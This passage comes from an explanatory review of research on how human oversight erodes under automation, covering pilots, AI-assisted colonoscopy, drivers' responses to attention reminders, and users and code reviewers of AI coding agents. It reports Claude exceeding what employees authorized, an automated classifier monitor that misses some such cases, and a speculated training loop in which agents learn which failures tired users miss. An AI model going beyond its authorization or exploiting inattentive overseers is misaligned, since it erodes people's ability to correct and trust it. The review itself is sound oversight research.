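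Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation handles much of the flying. The 16 pilots Casner and colleagues tested averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Eleven at least sometimes practiced with the autopilot off, but only two did so without the computer guidance that shows which way to steer. None practiced navigating with the older radio equipment, although all had trained on it.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying was still mostly sound. During arrivals, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds without the autopilot or guidance and 8% with the autopilot on, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots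 could still operate the old equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

The pilots also struggled with faulty instruments. The researchers had secretly switched off the system that normally alerts the crew to such faults. When the airspeed readings failed, every pilot noticed something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until a stall warning went off. Half of them set off the warning at least four times.

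In a study of 16 pilots by Casner and colleagues, those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow along while the automation flies keep their thinking skills, while those whose minds wander lose them. With so few pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.8. Weaker navigators may also be more prone to distraction. The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' earlier training instead of measuring it. The tests were also harder than normal flying because the copilot was told not to offer advice.

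Regulators have mostly encouraged hand-flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2013, and again in 2017, to give pilots chances to fly manually. That is sensible, but if Casner and colleagues are right, hand-flying mainly exercises the skills that fade least. The researchers recommend also practicing navigation and diagnosing failures, possibly on computer-based simulators.

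### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors who used AI became deskilled, meaning that they lost an ability that automation had taken over. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

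The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Detection fell at all four clinics, and by 6.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69.

The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so any other change that winter could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that workload might be responsible, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues trace the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed in ways the adjustment did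 not cover.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either this system helped much less than usual, or something lowered detection in all examinations that winter. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that some of AI's apparent benefit in the trials may come from doctors in the comparison groups performing worse than they used to.

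About two-thirds of the overall decline came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Doctors and clinics with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more typical rates in the next, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the two clinics that started highest.

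Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who expect the AI to spot growths might put more effort into exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which fits this view, although such growths were too rare for a firm conclusion. Budzyń and colleagues favor another explanation, that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. Researchers could separate lost skill from lost effort by withdrawing the AI for several weeks and measuring how quickly detection recovers.

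In the same exchange of letters, three of the study's researchers describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials. The study does not yet show how fast AI erodes medical skill.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, someone who uses an agent must follow its plans, judge its actions and answer its requests for approval while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces material faster than a person can review it. Users tire and start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also do less of the work themselves, so their ability to judge it declines.

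Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals would become even less informative. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss.

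The evidence gets weaker at each step. Experiments have shown directly that people become less attentive when they supervise automation alongside other work, and that they obey warnings less as the warnings are repeated. Studies have documented the shortcuts developers take. The case that skill fades rests largely on analogy with pilots and doctors, along with users' own accounts and early research, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop "potential".

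Their slogan also combines two separate effects. Watching an agent for hours can wear out a person's attention, but skills fade because the person has stopped doing the task. Someone who delegated the work and never checked it would lose those skills too, perhaps faster. Careful review may preserve some skill, as Casner and colleagues suspect it does for pilots who follow along with the automation.

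One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The tools do differ, but that does not show that people cannot adapt, and researchers would have to follow users for months to find out. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired user may not read them and that a wrong explanation can mislead.

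### What countermeasures have achieved

Short turns at manual work seem to do no harm and may help. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes, returned it to the person for ten minutes and repeated the cycle four times. People performed no worse after taking a task back. But while a task was automated, they noticed only 25% to 50% of the small deviations the researchers had added, so alternating did not make them monitor the automation closely.

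For longer periods, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off. The Polish clinics unintentionally came close to testing this. After the clinics introduced AI, their doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate fell. If AI did cause the fall, working without it about half the time was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better, since the examinations without AI did not show doctors what they had missed.

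Practice also has to resemble the failures people will face. Some of the pilots in the 747 simulator had at least sometimes practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they handled the faulty instruments no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect the training covered only a few familiar failures.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them record their own judgment first. De Jong reports that in experiments this reduced overreliance on average, but mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. De Jong also warns that users may get used to the prompts and answer them without thinking. Changing the prompts' appearance might slow this, as it did for security warnings, though even changing warnings lost some of their effect within three weeks.

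Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or retraining. Planted errors might also improve attention by making faults less rare. In the signal detection example, raising the share of faulty actions from 0.1% to 10% would increase the share of faults caught from 0.7% to 46%. But about one action in ten would then be fake, and the reviewer would also stop 1.8% of the sound ones. Planting fewer errors takes less time but gives only a rough estimate of any one person's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to over 90%.

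## How drivers disengage in their first weeks with driver assistance

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which does the steering. The driver must be ready to take over at any moment because these systems handle many common road features and situations poorly. To infer whether the driver is paying attention, the car uses a steering wheel sensor that detects small turning forces from the hands, or a camera that tracks where the driver is looking. If the expected signal is missing for too long, the car issues an attention reminder.

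*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the reminders escalated in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 running Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. First, a gray icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen with a written instruction and a flashing blue light, but no sound. After up to 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a tone sounded. If the driver still did nothing, the tones became continuous, the car slowed down and Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. The driver could end the sequence at any point before that by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention.

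### Ten drivers in a Volvo

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) filmed the ten Volvo drivers described earlier. Volvo's system, Pilot Assist, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

After announcing the results, IIHS found errors in how analysts had coded the video. The researchers recoded all the Volvo footage and dropped ten drivers of another model, whose data had not gone through the same validation. In the corrected data, according to IIHS, the Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. The 17-fold figure for hands-free driving also comes from the corrected data.

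The figure of 17 is probably a comparison with manual driving, although IIHS presents it as a comparison with the start of the study. Before the correction the figure was 12, which Reagan described as a comparison with manual driving. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same drivers again along with two more groups. For the last two weeks, they report an odds ratio for hands-free driving with Pilot Assist of 17.4 compared with manual driving and 9.55 compared with the first two weeks with Pilot Assist.

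Both ratios start from a very low level. With Pilot Assist on, the ten drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. The analysis also covers very little driving with Pilot Assist, about 1.6 hours in the first two weeks and 1.0 hour in the last two for all ten drivers combined. Total hands-free driving rose from about half a minute to just under four minutes, and from roughly five episodes to twenty. One or two drivers could account for such a change, and the odds ratio of 9.55 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 33.

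### Two more groups of Volvo drivers

The full trial had 29 drivers. Reagan and colleagues divided them into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial. In the table, distraction means handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming and similar activities. The odds ratios come from a statistical model, so they do not exactly match the raw shares.

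| Weeks 1–2 → weeks 3–4 | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10) | Group C (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours analyzed with Pilot Assist | 1.6 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.6 | 18.0 → 7.9 |
| Time distracted, Pilot Assist | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
| Time distracted, manual driving | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |
| Both hands off, Pilot Assist | 0.5% → 6.2% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 2.0% |
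| Odds ratio for distraction with Pilot Assist (95% interval) | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving during the first two weeks, but more distracted with it during the last two. This is consistent with drift, but the evidence is thin. Group A's interval just includes no change. The same drivers also became more distracted in manual driving (an odds ratio of 1.39), perhaps because they had got used to the borrowed car or the cameras. Dividing the odds ratio for Pilot Assist, 3.28, by 1.39 leaves a rise of about 2.4 times beyond the rise in manual driving.

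In group B, the whole increase came from eating, grooming and similar activities, which rose from 1.1% to 24% of the time with Pilot Assist. Use of electronics fell. Since 24% of 0.6 hours is less than nine minutes, a few meals eaten while driving could account for the increase.

Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its drivers held a phone 9% of the time, compared with 2% or less in the other groups. For this group, the researchers had changed their recruitment to find people who drove a lot on highways, and the training stressed the system's benefits more than its limits. Software updates had also made the lane centering cut out less often and the warnings more insistent.

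Drivers in group C may also have started to disengage too early for the comparison to detect it. On average, they used Pilot Assist for about two hours of the analyzed driving in the first two weeks, while drivers in group A averaged 16 minutes in the entire month. At that rate, the average group C driver passed group A's month of use in about two days. Reagan and colleagues likewise suggest that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead to distraction sooner. If so, hours of use measure a driver's experience with the system better than weeks do. But group C's drivers may simply have been more willing to pick up a phone.

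Some of the apparent drift may come from drivers who stopped using the system. Across the three groups, people used automation somewhat less in the last two weeks. Reagan and colleagues think some cautious drivers tried Pilot Assist, watched it closely and decided against it. Losing these attentive drivers would raise average distraction even if nobody else relaxed.

Drivers may also relax when automation handles only the speed. In *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) found that ten drivers were more disengaged while using adaptive cruise control in the second half of a four-week trial than in the first. The Volvo groups changed less consistently when they used cruise control on its own.

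### Learning the timing of the reminders

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who borrowed a Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. All but 72 of these reminders ended at the first stage, which is silent.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
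|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose 26% and the rate of escalations fell 64%. A change in attentiveness alone should have moved both rates in the same direction. The combination suggests that drivers learned how long they could ignore the car's reminders before it escalated.

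In the seconds around a first-stage reminder, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. Drivers who had let go took just under three seconds to put a hand back in both weeks, but in week four they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. In 126 cases, the driver nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Drivers also spent more of the time around a reminder looking away from the road and doing other things in week four.

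The 26% rise in reminders understates how much more often drivers had no hands on the wheel when reminded. In week one, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders, because a resting hand may not turn the wheel enough for the sensor to register it. By week four, that share had fallen to 43%. If those shares hold for every reminder, the number given to drivers with no hands on the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles.

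Escalations may have fallen partly because some beginners learned to notice a silent icon on the central screen, or learned how to respond to it. They would then respond in time without meaning to exploit the interval. This would not explain why they took their hands off more.

The safeguard did make long lapses rarer. The longer drivers look away from the road, the more likely they are to crash, so several short lapses may well be safer than one long one, unless they become so frequent that drivers pay little attention between them. Even people inclined to misuse the system seem to have learned from it. One driver, who accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, responded to the alerts faster as the month went on. The fall in lockouts therefore largely reflects one person's behavior.

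Autopilot treated force on the steering wheel as a sign of attention, and drivers learned to apply it. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned against teaching drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Mueller and colleagues coded behavior only during reminders and in the ten seconds before and after each one, so their figures do not measure distraction over a whole trip.

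### Six to eight weeks of commuting

New users may at first work harder supervising a car than driving it. For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) at the University of Utah recruited 30 commuters who had never used partial automation. Each commuter drove one of five car models to work for six to eight weeks. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, funded the study.

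Before and after those weeks, the commuters drove two highways with and without automation. A device on the forearm buzzed every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Slower responses mean driving is taking up more of a person's attention. The table gives the average response time in milliseconds.

| Road | Driving mode | Before | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
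| Straight highway | Manual | 431 | 419 |
| Straight highway | Partial automation | 476 | 439 |
| Winding mountain highway | Manual | 435 | 434 |
| Winding mountain highway | Partial automation | 483 | 479 |

Automation initially slowed responses by 45 milliseconds on the straight highway and 48 on the mountain highway. After weeks of practice, the gap had shrunk to 20 milliseconds on the straight highway but was still 45 in the mountains. Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers came to pay less attention to the driving where it was easy. The result fits the early caution of Volvo groups A and B. The smaller gap on the straight highway could also mean that the same vigilance took less effort, and the button-press times are consistent with both explanations. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity showed no significant effect of either automation or practice. A researcher also sat in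 the car during these tests, which would discourage carelessness.

Researchers filmed the drivers on their daily commutes, with nobody beside them. As the weeks went on, the drivers got more warnings from the cars and handled their phones more. They also said they were increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander, though still aware of the risks. In this study, acceptance and reliance increased together.

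However, automation may not have caused the extra phone use. On one random day each week, the researchers told the commuters to leave the automation off. Phone use rose over the weeks on those days too, and there was no sign that it rose faster with automation on. Overall, drivers also didn't do significantly more non-driving activities with automation on than on the days without it. They did more of these activities with automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand, but the stretches they chose to drive by hand were more often in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, where people are presumably less inclined to text.

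This is a problem for the ratio of 17 in the Volvo trial, because those drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist. Comparing early and late use of the same system avoids some of the difficulty, but the driver is also getting used to a new car. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate familiarity with Autopilot from familiarity with the Tesla. Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* by having drivers spend a month in instrumented cars without driving support, then two months in which they could use the support as they wished.

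### Hands-free systems and cameras

Manufacturers differ on whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. The Nissan and Tesla systems in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* required it, while those from Ford and General Motors allowed hands-free driving under certain conditions. A newer version of Nissan's system also allows it. Taking hands off the wheel, which counted as disengagement in the Volvo trial, is therefore allowed in some other cars, where the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

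General Motors' Super Cruise uses a camera to check that the driver is looking at the road, and Tesla's Autopilot has also used one since 2021. Nudging the wheel should not prevent alerts from a system that tracks gaze, but drivers could learn the timing of these alerts too and, for example, glance up just before one is due. The trials described here provide little evidence on this because the Volvos and Teslas in the monthlong trials monitored drivers through the steering wheel, and only one of the 30 Utah commuters drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise.

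Camera monitoring has not stopped many Super Cruise owners from thinking of their cars as self-driving. IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems for *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). The share who were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving was 53% for Super Cruise, 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The three groups of owners differed in age and sex, and had seen different advertising, such as Super Cruise commercials that showed drivers clapping along to a song. IIHS surveyed them only once, so the figures do not show whether this comfort grew with use.

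IIHS has since tried to raise the norm through ratings. Under its 2024 test protocol, *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards*, lane centering should share the steering with the driver instead of switching off whenever the driver adjusts the wheel, since switching off discourages people from steering at all. The system should also not work when the driver's seat belt is unfastened or automatic emergency braking is off. In the first round of ratings, many cars did not adequately monitor whether the driver was looking at the road, and many gave reminders that were too late or too weak, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US federal recommendations on how driver assistance should communicate with drivers were almost a decade old.

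### Whether the drivers were complacent

None of these trials measured whether the drivers became more likely to crash. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether people are safer with partial automation or without it, and a driver who eats while the car steers may be safer than one who eats while steering. But Reagan said in 2020 that investigators had named disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash they had examined that involved partial automation. Those crashes are not typical of driving with these systems, but they show what can happen when a driver doesn't notice that the automation has failed.

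Drivers' own experience could not have justified relaxing so soon. The 14 Tesla drivers averaged about 870 miles with Autopilot on. By the 3/n rule, a driver who saw no serious failure in 870 miles could rule out only failure rates above roughly one per 290 miles, and a system that failed that often would be very dangerous to leave unwatched.

### Whether the drift levels off

Drivers seem to settle almost at once on how much they use partial automation, though their attention can fall even while their use stays steady. The Utah commuters had it on for more than 70% of their highway driving, with no significant change over the weeks. In the study by Stapel and colleagues, drivers used it for 63% of highway time in Teslas and 57% in BMWs. Strayer and colleagues note that this use did not decline over the study's 12 weeks.

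The evidence on attention is mixed. First-stage reminders in the Teslas barely changed between the third and fourth weeks, and drivers in group C remained distracted about a third of the time. But the Utah commuters received more warnings and used their phones more over up to eight weeks of observation. The Utah team modeled those changes as a straight line, which cannot show a plateau, and only 12 of the 30 drivers provided data for the eighth week.

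The Volvo data allow a rough estimate of how quickly drivers disengage. If the two halves of the trial represent one week and three weeks of use, time with the system doubles 1.6 times between them. On that assumption, the log-odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by 0.75 per doubling in group A and 0.93 in group B, and fell by 0.06 in group C. The confidence intervals run from about zero to 1.5 for group A and from 0.1 to 1.7 for group B, so attention may fade quickly in the first month, but the pace is very uncertain.

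This pace is unlikely to last. If group A had kept it up for a year, its drivers would have been distracted more than 80% of the time, but group C, which had far more experience with the system, stayed at about 33%. Drivers most likely change quickly over the first hours or weeks of use and much more slowly after that, though a month is too short to confirm it. Mueller and colleagues say they do not know whether the behavior they saw in week four had stabilized.

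Longer recordings exist from the *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), which supplied the data for the Volvo and Tesla trials and was also designed to film owners in their own cars for more than a year. Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on Tesla owners over such longer periods was under way.

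## How users of AI agents stop approving each step

Coding agents leave a fuller record of how people supervise them than cars do, because the agent's software can log every approval and interruption. With cars, researchers have to judge the driver's attention from video.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading and editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. Given a task such as fixing a bug, the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. This loop continues until the agent finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it. Anthropic calls each run of the loop, from start to stop, a turn.

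People can check the agent at two points. Before an action, the agent can show a permission prompt with the proposed command and wait for a yes or no. Once the work is finished, somebody can review the code, which on shared projects usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a reviewer approves, comments on or sends back. The two checks catch different failures. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

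Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users who found this tiresome could write rules that allowed certain commands, or bypass the prompts altogether. Without a prompt, the agent doesn't wait for approval, and the user can stop it only after it has started.

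### Approving less and interrupting more

As described earlier, auto-approve use rose from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic published these figures in February 2026, and they cover Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

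Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that experienced users watch less and their extra interruptions don't make up for it. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the technology news site The Decoder summed up the data as showing that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

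Interruptions and approvals are hard to compare because a turn can contain many actions, and a user who approves by hand can refuse any of them. Suppose someone refuses 3% of permission prompts, the average Anthropic reported later in the year. If the refusals fall at random, that person steps in at least once in 14% of turns with five prompts (1 − 0.97⁵). If those refusals stopped and interruptions rose by 4 percentage points, the person would intervene less overall. Real refusals probably cluster in a few troublesome turns, which would lower the 14%, and some of them may already count as interruptions.

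Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of cases, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The five reasons Anthropic lists don't include stopping a dangerous action, though some corrections may have prevented one.

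Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Some of the rise in auto-approve may come from users discovering the setting. A user who wanted it on the first day but found it in the third week would look in the data like someone whose trust had grown.

The far end of the curve includes only people who used the tool often. Anthropic published its figures about five months after the earliest of these users signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day, weekends included. Their total hours may not have been unusual. Anthropic later put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, and at that rate a person would reach 750 sessions in five months if each lasted about 35 minutes. But somebody who opens the tool twice a day could not have reached that end of the curve, and might relax more slowly.

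To find out whether oversight has weakened or only changed form, researchers could plant the same faulty action in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many in each group stop it before it does damage. Anthropic could partly answer the question from its existing logs by reporting interruptions separately for sessions with and without auto-approve, on tasks of similar difficulty. The published averages do not show whether the people who use auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. If most interruptions come from users who still approve each step by hand, then users on auto-approve are mostly not watching.

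Data from Anthropic staff provide some evidence that users can be justified in intervening less. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the users worked for the company that built the tool.

### How people answer permission prompts

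By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. If the company counted the same way both times, the share of prompts that users refused fell by more than half, but the agent and its users had also changed.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user might approve 97% of them, and the high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive. Anthropic contrasts this rate with how users respond to plans that Claude presents for approval, 39% of which they reject. Users evidently can say no, but they may reject a plan as a matter of taste, whereas most commands just carry out something they have already asked for.

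Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, is better evidence, because every tester saw one command they should have refused. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A better product is unlikely to explain that decline, since the agent does not improve within a session. The decline is about 1.36 in log-odds, or 0.027 per prompt if it happened over 50 prompts. That matches the rate per warning in the field study of phone-app permissions, though the match may be a coincidence because the settings were so different. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous command appeared may also have been people who clicked through quickly from the start. Unless the command's position was random, some of the decline reflects differences between people.

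The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Testers refused 137 of those (15%), but only six of the 116 that the check let through (5%), which were the ones where a second opinion would have helped. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Users' settings also show relaxed oversight. Many people who formally still approved actions by hand had exempted the most dangerous kinds. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules for shell commands, and nearly all of those rules were very broad. Five percent of users let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Sixty-two percent had at least once bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter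 of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

### The switch to automated checks

Anthropic introduced the automated check, called auto mode, as a preview on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14, it became the default for Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. People who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and those who had pinned a setting saw no change. Large organizations on Enterprise plans still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change that.

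On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations. Within about ten weeks, the norm had moved from users approving each action to users approving only those the software flags. Auto mode had also spread beyond the coding tool in which Anthropic had tested it.

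In auto mode, Claude Code does not check harmless actions, such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's project, which are easy to undo. A second AI model, the classifier, assesses everything else. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and reasons at more length only about actions that look suspicious. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

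Auto mode's effect on oversight depends on how a person used the tool before. It gives less say to users who had carefully approved every command, but adds an automated check for those who had bypassed the prompts. It also suspends very broad standing rules while it is on, so Python commands that users had exempted from approval are now checked automatically. Users had already stopped overseeing those commands, so the new default partly formalized what they were already doing.

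Anthropic argues for the change by saying that an automated check does better than habitual clicking. Besides the tester experiment, it examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how common harm is in ordinary use.

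Anthropic is measuring a product it sells, and it expects to benefit commercially from the move to auto mode. It reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, and says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newest models running for hours. Anthropic also chose to compare auto mode with testers who had none of their own work at risk, which is an easy standard to beat.

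In the earlier, more cautious engineering post, Anthropic's engineers reported testing the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorized. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and says it should not replace careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic gave similar advice when it changed the default, but the new default also applies to people who never read that advice.

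Other evidence suggests that users also pushed for the change. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had started to build its own version before auto mode existed. Nuro's engineers hated answering the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer set up a small model that approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic chose to publish this customer story, though it fits the settings data.

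OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. If such checks become standard, the human's remaining task will be to notice when they fail. Anthropic has shown that the classifier's performance does not decline over a session, but it has not shown how closely people watch once they rely on it.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

Changes over time are better documented at the second checkpoint, the review of finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They made 11,429 reviews of code from agents such as GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor over about seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

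| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The odds of approval nearly doubled. The table compares the two extremes, so the change is smaller when each person's reviews are split at the midpoint in time, with approval rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Because the same people appear at both ends, the departure of careful reviewers cannot explain the rise, though it might in Anthropic's data.

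Approval rates rose for agents' pull requests but fell for human-written ones in the same projects, according to reviews collected by Yu and colleagues. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. These figures cover the whole pool of reviewers in each calendar month, so they do not show that the same individuals became more lenient toward agents and stricter toward people. The kind of work may also have changed. If people gave the simple fixes to agents and kept the difficult ones, human-written pull requests would have become harder to approve.

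Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the change. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more while still inspecting just as thoroughly, but these reviewers commented 22% less. Those whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56).

The argument uses comments to measure reviewers' effort, but comments also depend on how much there is to criticize. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read it as carefully as before would both approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, and they say that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

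The agents had probably improved during the study, since all of them received updates during 2025. The length of task that AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At either pace, it would have at least doubled during the study. That measures capability on test problems, and better models may also attempt more ambitious changes. But the median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same.

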